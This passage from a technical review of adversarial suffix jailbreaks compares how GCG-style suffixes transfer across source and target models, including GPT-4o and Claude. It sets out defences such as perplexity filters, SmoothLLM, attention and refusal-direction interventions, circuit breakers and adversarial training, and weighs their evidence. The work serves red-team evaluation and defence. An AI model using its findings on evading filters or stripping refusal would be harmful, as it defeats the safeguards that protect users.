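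The highest loss is also awkward to minimise. Only the worst model influences the next step, and once the suffix improves on that model, another becomes the worst, so the search can swing back and forth. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, studied a compromise for image attacks. For a suffix, with Fₖ as the loss on model k, it would be

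minimise over s, maximise over w: Σₖ wₖ Fₖ(s) − (γ/2) · Σₖ (wₖ − 1/K)²

The K weights wₖ are at least 0 and add up to 1. The maximisation moves weight to the models with the highest losses, while the second term penalises unequal weights. With γ = 0 the objective equals the highest loss among the models, and with a very large γ it approaches their average loss. On handwritten digits, the same altered image fooled all four source networks in 90.16% of cases with this method and 48.17% with plain averaging.

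*Strength in Numbers* (2018) reports the opposite for another set of four image networks, where minimising the highest loss gave a much weaker attack than minimising the mean. The two results may be compatible, because the second target was a classifier that averages the four networks' predictions, and an attacker can fool such a classifier without fooling every network.

### Reaching a model outside the ensemble

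For transfer, the attacker wants a low loss on a target that is not among the source models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, treat the source models as a sample from all possible targets. With only a few of them, the average loss can be a poor estimate of the loss on a new one. They approximate each model's loss near its own best attack point pᵢ as

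Lᵢ(x) ≈ Lᵢ(pᵢ) + ½ (x − pᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (x − pᵢ)

where Hᵢ measures how sharply the loss curves. An attack should transfer well if the loss is flat around it and the models' best points lie nearby. In one dimension with Hᵢ = 1, two models with best points at −1 and 1 each add 0.5 to their minimum loss at the midpoint. If the best points are at −3 and 3, the midpoint is the same but each model adds 4.5. An image attack that Chen and colleagues designed to find flat regions close to every model's best point beat a standard ensemble attack by 30% against strong defences.

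More source models also help with images, up to a point. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, attacked eight target classifiers using up to 20 source models. With a standard attack, the mean success rate was 72.6% with four source models and 93.2% with all 20, which took five times as much computation. Using four models chosen at random from the 20 at each step gave 88.4% with the same computation as a fixed four. The largest gains were on two vision transformers, an architecture absent from the source models. Success on these rose from just over 50% with four source models to more than 85% with all 20.

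The evidence for suffixes is thinner. These are Zou and colleagues' success rates on 388 requests to commercial models from 2023:

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two suffixes, each from two Vicuna models | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| One suffix from two Vicuna and two Guanaco models | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
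| The three suffixes joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| All four strings tried in turn | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

Adding Guanaco raised the success rate greatly on Claude 1 but lowered it somewhat on GPT-4. The first two rows are based on only three suffixes, so we can't separate the effect of the extra source models from luck in the search. Vicuna and Guanaco are also fine-tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA, so the four source models were less varied than four unrelated models would be.

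Trying all the strings in turn necessarily did best on every target, because it counts every success of the individual strings. If the three strings whose GPT-4 results appear in the table succeeded independently, together they would break about 65% of requests (1 − 0.655 × 0.709 × 0.758). The measured figure was 46.9%, even with a fourth string, so the strings largely broke the same requests.

A longer search on the source models can hurt transfer. In the four-model run, success on commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, although the loss on the source models did not rise again. Zou and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting to the source models.

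*Snare* (2026) compares three source models and finds that suffixes from Llama-3-8B transfer best to other architectures. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) offers a possible reason why using several source models might help. When another model's tokeniser splits the suffixes again, 84.0% of tokens stay the same for suffixes optimised on several models, compared with 81.1% for those optimised on one. The paper takes this as evidence of shared adversarial patterns, but the difference is small, and a suffix can lose its effect even if its tokens stay the same.

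### Pooled suffixes and the GPT-4o comparison

Rajput and Subramanyam attribute much of SALSA's success on GPT-4o to pooling training data from several source models. They argue that mixing the data dilutes patterns peculiar to one model and makes patterns common to several stand out. Their evidence comes from running four attacks on the same 100 requests, with each attack using 100 suffixes per request.

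| Attack | Source models | ASR on GPT-4o | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmpleGCG-Plus | Llama-2 | 1% | 0.2–5.4% |
| AmpleGCG-Plus | Vicuna and Guanaco added | 22% | 15.0–31.1% |
| Random draws from SALSA's training list | Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 | 32% | 23.7–41.7% |
| SALSA | Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 | 45% | 35.6–54.8% |

The first two rows come closest to testing pooling, because both use the same type of generator. The rise from 1% to 22% is too large to be chance, but it might come from which source models were added rather than from pooling itself. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, so it may resemble GPT-4o more than Llama-2 does. A generator trained only on Vicuna suffixes might do just as well, but the comparison reports no such test.

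The filter may have changed as well. In their own transfer experiments, Kumar and colleagues searched on two Vicuna and two Guanaco models together, without Llama-2, and kept only the suffixes that broke all four. If Rajput and Subramanyam used that version of the generator, the second row replaces the source model instead of adding to it, and its suffixes had already been selected for transfer between models. SALSA's list can include suffixes that work only on Gemma-2, because it has no such requirement.

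AmpleGCG-Plus and SALSA differ in almost every way, including the type of generator and the suffixes it learned from. Drawing suffixes at random from SALSA's training list removes its generator from the comparison. These random draws beat AmpleGCG-Plus by 10 points, which suggests that the list is effective even without the generator. But if there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 11% of the time.

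SALSA's list also draws unevenly on its three model families. Three quarters of the suffixes come from Gemma-2, while 299 come from Qwen2.5 and only 113 from Llama-3.1. Mixing should therefore dilute patterns peculiar to Gemma-2 the least. Rajput and Subramanyam leave the effect of the proportions to future work. One could test it directly by training the same generator several times on lists of equal length, some from a single source model and some from all three.

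Kumar and colleagues measured 18% for AmpleGCG-Plus on GPT-4o, close to the 22% in the table. Using 200 suffixes per request should have raised their figure, though requiring two judges to agree should have lowered it. They tested only 50 requests, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 31%, so the two results are compatible but neither is precise enough to confirm the other.

### Poor transfer across 13 open models

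Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) report results much less favourable to the attacker in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. They ran GCG on various source models, alone and in summed-loss ensembles, and tried the suffixes on 13 open models. For each set of source models, they made three suffixes in independent searches of up to 24 hours. They used the same 25 requests for the search and the test, so new requests cannot explain a suffix's failure on a new model.

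Their measure was the increase in success due to the suffix:

ΔASR = max(0, ASR with the suffix − ASR without it)

This keeps a model that answers harmful requests anyway from making a suffix look effective. A trained classifier, Llama Guard, judged the answers.

The first test used the three sets of source models from Zou and colleagues' paper. Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B, Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B, but transfer was inconsistent even among models of this kind. On six models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, the mean ΔASR was close to zero. Suffixes did not even transfer between Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat, in either direction. Two other attack methods, BEAST and AutoDAN, also transferred poorly.

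The six resistant models had been trained with preference optimisation, which uses judgements about which of two answers is better, while the others had only been trained to imitate example answers. Meade and colleagues found the same divide when they attacked models directly. After 100 search steps, the ΔASR was at least 40 points on five models trained by imitation and zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat and one of the Starling models. One of the five had been trained on Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers and refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably, but it lacked that model's resistance to suffixes.

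It is less clear that preference optimisation causes the resistance. Developers had also put several of the six models through extensive testing by people. In the one controlled comparison, Meade and colleagues trained two copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data, one by imitation and one by preference optimisation. Both were about equally easy to attack. Meade and colleagues suspect that the model was too small or had too little data, which would mean that preference optimisation produces resistance only under some conditions.

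Meade and colleagues attribute the disagreement with Zou and colleagues' more alarming results mainly to the wider range of models in their own study. When they copied Zou and colleagues' set-up, including a judge that looks for refusal phrases, they got similar success rates on the models both groups had tested. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little on GPT-4.

The number of attempts explains much of the apparent conflict with SALSA, which used suffixes from other models to break 96% of requests on Llama-2-13B-Chat with 100 attempts each, but only 5% with one. At 5%, a suffix would break about one of Meade and colleagues' 25 requests on average, and none about 28% of the time. A mean close to zero for single suffixes is therefore compatible with breaking nearly every request with 100 attempts. Poor average transfer offers a defender little protection against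 someone who can make many attempts.

Transfer also seems to depend on how closely the source and target models are related. Hofer and colleagues optimised universal suffixes for prompt injection on Qwen3-4B. The suffixes succeeded in 47.5% of cases on that model, 36.0% on Qwen3-32B and 29.6% on Qwen3-235B. They mostly failed on models outside the Qwen family, with a partial exception of 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Llama 2 results show that suffixes do not always transfer within a family, although it may be easier to make a model follow a planted instruction than to make it answer a request it has learned to refuse.

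### AutoAttack and the rule that every attack must fail

Research on images has made attacks in turn into a standard test. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, noted that many defences had looked strong only because their inventors had tested them with weak or badly tuned attacks. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as safe only if all four fail. For n images,

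robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ minₖ cₖ(i)

where cₖ(i) is 1 if the classifier still labels image i correctly under attack k, and 0 otherwise. Adding an attack can lower this score but never raise it.

Two of the attacks follow the gradients of different losses, the third looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth searches at random without using gradients. The variety matters because a defence can disable one type of attack without making the classifier safer. For example, if a classifier is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero. An attack that follows this gradient then has no direction to follow, but a random search may still succeed.

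AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. One defence it was tested on had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4% and an accuracy of 79.3% on unaltered images. The smallest-change attack did not lower the 79.3%, the two gradient attacks lowered it to 40.0% and 32.3%, and random search lowered it to 20.4%. The four together lowered it to 18.5%, because the other attacks broke some images that random search missed. Across 49 models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the models' inventors had reported for all but one, and the drop exceeded 10 points for 13 of them.

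Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. The RobustBench leaderboard has used it to test more than 120 defences. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains that the leaderboard also gives the best known accuracy for each defence, since a different attack may reveal weaknesses that AutoAttack misses. The paper replaces AutoAttack's four hand-picked attacks with an automatic search for good combinations.

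A test of a suffix defence could use the same rule and count a request as safe only if every attack on it fails. The attacks should work in different ways, for example a gradient search against the defended model, a generator of gibberish and a generator of readable text. However, each added attack gives the judge another chance to mark a failed attack as a success. Image tests avoid this problem because a predicted label is either right or wrong.

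### Separate successes and joint success

AutoAttack tests one classifier at a time, so any successful attack counts against that classifier. The same rule can mislead when a system has several defences. Suppose a tester tries 100 suffixes against two filters separately, and each filter misses 10. An attacker can therefore beat either filter alone, but a prompt must pass both to reach the model, and anywhere from 0 to 10 of the suffixes could do so. If the misses were independent, about one suffix would pass both filters.

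To show that the defences fail jointly, a tester has to send the same prompt through all of them and still get a harmful answer from the model. An attacker looking for such a prompt needs the worst-case objective, with defences in place of source models, because a single defence is enough to block the prompt.

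## Testing one filter or one model change against the whole family

A single defence could block a whole suffix family if every working suffix in it depended on the same property. The defence would block or disarm every text with that property, including suffixes its developer had never seen. The model would also wrongly refuse harmless prompts with the property, or answer them less well.

It is hard to show that every working suffix has a given property, because another way of generating suffixes may produce working ones that lack it. Researchers have tried properties of the suffix's text and properties of what happens inside the model.

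### Filters for unnatural text

GCG's suffixes look like noise, so high perplexity is the most obvious candidate. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter that computes

log perplexity = −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

for a prompt of n tokens and flags the prompt if the value is above a threshold. A second version splits the prompt into windows of ten tokens and flags it if any window is above the threshold. They set both thresholds to the highest value among the plain harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set.

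On five models, at most 1% of GCG prompts passed the first filter and none passed the second. However, the filters also flagged an average of 6.3% and 8.9% of harmless instructions, respectively. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16%, depending on which model computed the perplexity. Jain and colleagues considered dropping one harmless request in ten untenable, and suggested passing flagged prompts to another defence instead of rejecting them.

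Some false alarms are hard to avoid because code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes. A survey, *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), also cites an early study that found many false positives when a filter relied on perplexity alone. *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used a perplexity threshold of 884, which flagged 10% of more than 20,000 ordinary user prompts. GCG's suffixes for Vicuna-7B averaged over 300 times that value, so a defender could set a much higher threshold against GCG.

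But raising the threshold does nothing against readable suffixes. AutoDAN, an attack by Zhu and colleagues, builds a suffix from left to right, favouring tokens that both read naturally and make the affirmative opening more likely. They compared it with GCG on Vicuna-7B, searching for suffixes on 25 requests and testing them on 25 others.

| Suffixes | Mean perplexity | ASR without filter | ASR with filter |
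|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 287,884 | 96% | 0% |
| GCG with a penalty on perplexity | 1,143 | 87% | 21% |
| AutoDAN | 12 | 88% | 88% |

AutoDAN's suffixes had lower perplexity than most ordinary prompts, whose median was 126. Getting AutoDAN's success rate below 60% would have required the filter to flag over 90% of ordinary prompts. The judge checked only for refusal phrases and, compared with hand-labelled answers, overestimated success on Vicuna-7B by about ten points. Even so, the filter clearly gave no protection. It also made no difference to AutoDAN on Pythia-12B, but that model answered 84% of the requests without any suffix.

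Other methods also produce suffixes with low perplexity. Basani and Zhang found that GASP's perplexity stayed low whichever of several models computed it, so switching to another model probably wouldn't help the filter catch these suffixes. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports a median perplexity of 23 for its suffixes and 29,885 for GCG's, but notes that this advantage doesn't extend to defences that assess what a prompt means. Gibberish suffixes can also get past a perplexity filter. Liao and Sun report that AmpleGCG succeeded on 80% of requests despite such a filter, using 100 suffixes per request.

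### Random edits and a vote

Gibberish suffixes are also fragile. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) tested GCG suffixes that succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. Randomly changing 10% of the characters in each suffix reduced the success rate to below 1%.

SmoothLLM, the defence they built on this finding, makes N copies of each prompt and randomly changes q% of the characters in each copy. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt because the defence cannot locate a suffix. The model answers every copy, and a judge marks each answer as harmful or harmless. SmoothLLM then returns one of the answers that match the majority verdict.

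The defence comes with a mathematical guarantee if the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters change. From k, q and the lengths of the prompt and suffix, one can calculate α, the probability that a single edited copy fails to jailbreak the model. The probability that the whole defence succeeds is then

Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

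which is the chance that the attack fails on at least half of the copies. With ten copies and α = 0.8, it is 99.4%. With α = 0.3, it is only 15%, which is worse than the 30% from a single copy. Voting therefore helps when one round of edits usually breaks the suffix, and makes things worse when it usually doesn't.

In tests with more than six copies, random replacements kept GCG's success rate below 1% on both models. SmoothLLM also reduced AmpleGCG's success rate to nearly zero, so it worked against suffixes from a generator as well as from a search. It was less effective against PAIR, whose prompts are ordinary sentences that usually keep their meaning when a few letters change. PAIR's success rate fell by half on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it fell by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

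The defence makes the same edits to honest users' prompts, which lowers the model's accuracy. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%, and Vicuna's fell from 77.4% to 71.9%. The model also has to generate an answer for every copy. To limit the loss of accuracy, Robey and colleagues suggest answering the unedited prompt unless the answers to all the copies are harmful. They report that this keeps the protection, but it is hard to see how, because when the edits break a suffix, the rule as they describe it would have the model answer the attacker's original prompt with the suffix intact.

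The condition behind the guarantee rarely holds, as Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found when they counted how often GCG suffixes survived edits. On Llama 2, with k characters replaced at random, the success rate was roughly

ASR(k) = 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

so it levels off at about 1.3% instead of reaching zero. They propose a weaker condition, in which an edited prompt with at least k changes to the suffix still works with a probability of at most ε. This gives

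α ≥ (1 − ε) · Pr(at least k changes fall in the suffix)

In the worked example, with ε = 0.05 and k = 6, ten copies are enough to guarantee that the defence succeeds at least 95% of the time.

That guarantee applies to a suffix whose own survival rate is at most ε, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate ε by averaging over many suffixes. Suppose 95% of a family always fails after editing and 5% always survives. The average survival rate is 5%, but no number of copies will stop the suffixes that always survive, and an attacker who draws 100 suffixes will almost certainly get at least one of them. A defender who wants to protect against a whole family therefore needs to know how survival rates vary between suffixes. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker does not adapt to the defence, and the experiments covered only two 7-billion-parameter models.

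### Suffixes that dominate the model's attention

Gibberish suffixes have high perplexity and are fragile, but readable suffixes work without either trait. Attackers might find it harder to avoid a property of how suffixes act inside the model.

Chat systems insert a few fixed tokens, called the template, between the user's text and the model's answer. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* traces the effect of GCG suffixes to these tokens. In 1,000 successful jailbreaks, the study switched off attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, between the suffix and the template. Nearly all the attacks then failed. Switching off attention between the suffix and the answer stopped attacks only occasionally.

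The attacks might have failed without this route only because the model no longer started with "Sure". To check, the study repeated the test with the affirmative opening already in place. For most suffixes, over 60% of the attacks still failed, so these suffixes do more than produce the opening.

A second experiment did the reverse, using 300 pairs of prompts. Each pair shared a request, but one prompt had a suffix that failed and the other had a suffix that worked. Copying the attention output at the template positions from the successful prompt into the failed one turned most failures into successes. For GCG suffixes on Gemma-2-2B, the main model in the study, the route through the template is therefore necessary and mostly sufficient for the attack to succeed.

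To measure how strongly a suffix uses this route, the study defines its dominance at the last template token as

dominance = (suffix's contribution · total attention output) / |total attention output|²

The dominance scores of all earlier tokens add up to 1. In the upper half of the model's layers, GCG suffixes scored over 1.5 times as high as other kinds of suffix, including handwritten jailbreaks. The influence of the harmful request almost disappeared.

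More universal suffixes tended to have higher dominance. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62) in the layer where it was strongest. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation was 0.62. Both correlations are moderate, so a suffix's universality must also depend on other things. The pattern also held among attacks that the model refused, so high dominance is not just a by-product of success.

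The proposed defence weakens this route without retraining the model or identifying which tokens belong to a suffix. It finds the 1% of connections from the user's text to the template that have the highest attention scores, and reduces their strength to a tenth. The table shows its effect on 1,500 GCG prompts per model and on two measures of normal use. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

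| Model | GCG success rate | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 60% → 9% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60% → 16% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% → 24% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

The starting rate is 60% on every model because the study used prompts selected to give 60% successes, 20% failures and 20% borderline cases. The defence therefore removed between 60% and 84% of the successes. It impaired normal use only slightly, but neither benchmark was designed to detect false refusals, such as refusals to answer harmless questions on sensitive topics.

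The remaining success rate of 9% is high, because at least one of ten independent prompts like these would work about 61% of the time. The suffixes do share a mechanism, but this way of targeting it does not stop the whole family. The connections with the highest attention scores may not matter most for the jailbreak, and the study suggests that a better rule for selecting connections could improve the result. The study did not test the defence on readable suffixes or on suffixes optimised against it.

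### Restoring the refusal direction

Another possible shared property is the suppression of an internal signal to refuse. Researchers estimate this signal by comparing the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, on harmful and harmless prompts. The refusal direction is

r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

Replacing an activation x with x − (x · r̂) r̂, where r̂ is this direction scaled to length 1, removes the part of x that lies along the direction. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) summarises the main evidence, a 2024 study in which Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models. Removing the direction suppressed refusals, and adding it made the models refuse even harmless requests, such as listing the benefits of yoga.

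If all suffixes worked by weakening the refusal signal, strengthening it should stop them all. Cakar and colleagues partly tested whether suffixes work this way by searching for ones that reduce the signal inside Llama-2-7B-Chat, instead of ones that make an affirmative opening more likely. They then used a check for refusal phrases and two trained judges to score the model's answers to new harmful requests.

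| Condition | No refusal phrase | Harmful, first judge | Harmful, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG suffix | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Suffix that reduces the signal in all layers and positions | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Refusal direction removed from the activations | 98% | 54% | 62% |

Removing the direction itself produced many harmful answers, while the suffixes mostly produced answers that were neither refusals nor helpful. Cakar and colleagues searched for only 200 steps, so the suffixes may not have reduced the signal enough. The gibberish in the suffixes may also have distracted the model from the request. Either way, the 91% is not good evidence that suffixes can jailbreak a model through this direction alone.

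In the same study, Cakar and colleagues tried a faster search, based on the affirmative opening, on Google's Gemma 3 models. Judged by refusal phrases, the search succeeded 34% of the time on the 4-billion-parameter version and never on the 12-billion-parameter one. The researchers suggest that larger models may spread refusal over more directions, but they did not measure this, and the limited search may have been too weak.

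*Centered Ablation* (November 2026) tests strengthening the refusal signal as a defence against readable jailbreak templates. Eight templates changed the models' activations in different ways, with an average cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between the changes. But all eight reduced the refusal signal, a shared property that a single defence could use.

The protection was still uneven. On Llama-3.1-8B, the paper's method reduced the average success rate of four templates not used in its development to 0.5%, compared with 3.3% for an older way of strengthening the signal. On Gemma-2-9B, it held three of the templates to success rates of 0 to 16%, but the fourth, which tells the model to play an evil confidant, still succeeded 54 to 69% of the time. The older method caused fewer false refusals, so neither was better overall. A defender who knows that every attack weakens the same signal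 still has to work out how much to strengthen it, and strengthening it enough to stop the attack that is hardest to block may make the model refuse ordinary requests.

Removing the wrong direction from a model's activations can disable its safety training. *Centered Ablation* also tried removing the average change that jailbreak templates cause. That change points largely opposite to the refusal direction, and removing a direction also removes its opposite, so a Qwen model's refusals of plain harmful requests fell from 91% to 3%.

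A single direction may not capture refusal. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites a study that compared harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topics and found no direction that controlled refusal, so the usual estimate of this direction may partly reflect differences in topic. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training a model on refusals with varied openings can spread refusal over more dimensions and weaken attacks that remove a single direction. Such training might also make it harder to restore refusal by strengthening one direction.

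### Circuit breakers

A suffix can lack any particular quirk of GCG, but a successful attack by definition produces a harmful answer. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced a defence, called circuit breakers, that acts on the internal states that accompany such answers. Training pushes these states away from those of the original model, so that the model can no longer continue a harmful answer properly. Training also uses a set of harmless examples, on which it keeps the states close to the original. A related version leaves the model's states unchanged and adds a detector that stops the answer when a harmful state appears.

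This is the best argument so far for a defence covering unseen suffixes, because the defence doesn't depend on what the suffix looks like or how it overcomes the refusal. It must still detect harmful states that differ from those in its training examples, so its coverage depends on the choice of examples.

Kumar and colleagues applied circuit breakers to Llama-2-7B-Chat and tried 200 suffixes from the generator AmpleGCG-Plus on each of 100 test requests. None succeeded. When they extended the test to all 520 requests in AdvBench, 65 suffixes succeeded, across 10 requests (1.9%). Of those 65 suffixes, 43 were not in the generator's training data, so a blocklist of the training suffixes would have missed them.

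The first result, zero successes on 100 requests, is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, so it does not establish complete coverage. A random sample of 100 from the 520 requests would miss all ten breakable ones about 12% of the time. The larger set may also have been easier to break because it includes the 318 requests used to train the generator.

If every request received 200 suffixes, the 65 successes came from 104,000 attempts, so the defence stopped about 99.94% of them. If the attempts were independent and the requests equally difficult, about 12% of requests, or roughly 61 of the 520, would be broken within 200 attempts at that success rate. Only ten were broken, and about 3% of the suffixes tried on those ten worked. The defence therefore seems to be weak on a few requests rather than slightly weak on all of them, and a tester who tried many suffixes on too few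 requests could easily miss the weak ones.

The apparent weak spots may be judging errors. Two judges had to agree on each success, but if both wrongly counted about 0.06% of the 104,000 answers as successes, that would account for all 65. Someone would have to read those 65 answers to rule this out. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the new suffixes lead to internal states unlike those in the circuit breakers' training data. This is plausible, but they did not compare the states.

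The generator had learned from suffixes that worked on the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat and had no training against circuit breakers. The test therefore shows that the defence stops nearly all of a family made for the original model, including suffixes that neither the generator nor the defence had trained on. It does not show how many suffixes a search against the defended model would find, and an attacker could start that search from the 65 successes. The test also did not measure false refusals, so the 99.94% is not evidence that circuit breakers can block the family while keeping false refusals at a level a real service would accept.

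## Training a model on part of the family

A defender with a suffix generator can train the model to refuse harmful requests with sampled suffixes appended, which is a more direct approach than circuit breakers. This is a form of adversarial training, and its value depends on whether the model also refuses requests with suffixes it was not trained on.

### A search inside the training loop

Adversarial training is a min-max problem, with a search for attacks inside the usual search for good weights:

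min over θ: E[ max over s in S: L(θ, x + s) ] + U(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a harmful request and S for the suffixes available to the attacker. One common loss, which *MixAT* (2025) uses in a comparison of training methods, is

L = log p(harmful answer | x + s) − log p(refusal | x + s)

The inner search looks for the suffix that most favours the harmful answer, and the outer one changes the weights to make a refusal more likely. U is the ordinary training loss on harmless requests. Without it, the model could meet the training objective by refusing every request.

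The inner search for the worst suffix takes the most compute, because that suffix changes whenever the weights do. R2D2, which keeps updating GCG suffixes during training, takes over 100 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model. Generators are much faster. At six minutes per search, finding one GCG suffix for each of 1,000 requests would take 100 hours, while AmpleGCG could write 200 suffixes for every one of those requests in about 67 minutes total.

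A generator only samples suffixes, so the highest loss among 200 samples may be well below the true maximum. It has also learned from suffixes that worked on the original model. Once training has made these fail, further training on them does little to improve the model, and the defender has to find suffixes that work on the current weights and retrain the generator on them.

### What to keep out of the training data

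A test of such training should use requests that were not in the training data and suffixes at three distances from it:

- **New suffixes from the same generator.** Success here shows that the model has learned more than a list. Candidates from one GCG search can differ by a single token, so a random split would put near-copies of the training suffixes in the test set. The tester should assign whole searches to one side or the other.
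- **Suffixes from another source model.** If the defence fails on these, it probably relies on quirks of the models that supplied the training data.
- **Suffixes from another method.** A model trained on gibberish from GCG should also face readable suffixes, for example, and suffixes from a search that does not use gradients.

Each block rate needs a false refusal rate from the same model at the same settings. Otherwise a developer could report the block rate of a very cautious version and the helpfulness of a less cautious one.

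The test also needs a control model trained on the same harmful requests without suffixes. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) shows why. It describes a defence that selects some of a model's attention heads and rescales their output. The defence is normally trained on a mix of plain harmful requests, handwritten jailbreaks and GCG prompts, but one experiment trained it on each type alone.

| Harmful training examples | Attacks rejected | Harmless requests answered | Over-refusal rate |
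|---|---|---|---|
| All three types | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% |
| Plain requests only | 96.4% | 98.5% | 10.3% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks only | 98.3% | 97.0% | 11.1% |
| GCG prompts only | 97.2% | 98.0% | 11.4% |

Training on plain requests worked about as well as training on everything, so including the suffixes added almost nothing here. The rejection rates are averages over attacks and could hide a weakness against one of them. They are also too low to stop a persistent attacker. If 3.6% of attacks get through and attempts are independent, at least one of 20 attempts will succeed about half the time.

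### Short suffixes in training, long ones in the attack

Suffixes from one method can differ in length, and longer ones are usually stronger but take longer to find. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025, NeurIPS) concluded that training on suffixes of length proportional to √M is enough to defend against suffixes of length proportional to M.

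They proved this for a much simpler system than a chatbot. The model is a transformer with one layer and linear attention, and its task is linear regression. Each prompt contains N solved examples, pairs of a vector x and a number y = w · x, followed by a new x whose y the model has to predict. The attacker adds M more examples as a suffix and may move the x in each of them by a distance of up to ε. The model trains against suffixes of length M_train and then faces suffixes of length M_test. Its expected error under the worst attack is at most

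O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴)

where d is the number of dimensions of x and O(…) means "at most a constant times". The result assumes that both suffix lengths are at most proportional to N, that ε grows in proportion to √d, and that the spread of the examples is bounded. It also assumes that training starts from a particular kind of initial weights and runs until it converges. Training minimises an upper limit on the adversarial loss, because the loss itself was too hard to analyse.

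Only the last term depends on the suffix lengths, and it equals N²(√M_test / M_train)⁴. If the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, doubling the training length keeps the term the same. Training with a suffix of 20 examples gives the same bound against a suffix of 100 as training with 10 gives against 25.

The theorem supports a narrower claim than "short training defeats long attacks". It gives an upper bound on the error, so it does not prove that training on even shorter suffixes would fail. The square-root rule also assumes that N is fixed. If the original prompt and the attack grow together, the factor N² grows too. To keep the last term constant, M_train must then grow in proportion to √(N · M_test), which is as fast as the attack itself. The theorem covers only longer attacks of the same kind, so it offers no guarantee against a different method.

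Fu and colleagues also trained five chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. For GCG attacks, the ASR rose with √M_test / M_train on every model, with correlations above 0.7. This agrees with the theory but doesn't establish the square root, because other formulas that increase with attack length and decrease with training length might fit as well.

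The practical result is more convincing. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the attack success rate by at least 30% in every setting, including against 120-token attacks. It took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

The results for other attacks varied. AmpleGCG's success rate fell to nearly zero in most cases, which is good evidence that training on GCG suffixes protects against a generator that learned from GCG. For two other suffix attacks, BEAST and GCQ, the link with the length ratio was clear on only some of the models. PAIR, which rewrites the whole prompt, kept working. On Vicuna-7B its success rate fell from 84% to 42% after training on 20-token suffixes, and was 55% after training on 50-token ones. Training on longer gibberish apparently gave no further protection against readable attacks. The trained models still wrote answers about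 as good as those of an older OpenAI model, but that comparison does not measure false refusals.

### Methods left out of training

*MixAT* compares training on several types of attack and tests for false refusals. The table shows results for Zephyr-7B. PAP is an attack that paraphrases a request persuasively. The last column shows how often the model answered harmless requests that look harmful.

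| Training attacks | GCG | PAP | Handwritten jailbreaks | Any of seven attacks | Harmless lookalikes answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| GCG suffixes (R2D2) | 0% | 65% | 45% | 77.5% | 34% |
| Paraphrases | 55% | 2.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94% |
| Shifted embeddings | 5% | 40% | 5% | 70% | 51% |
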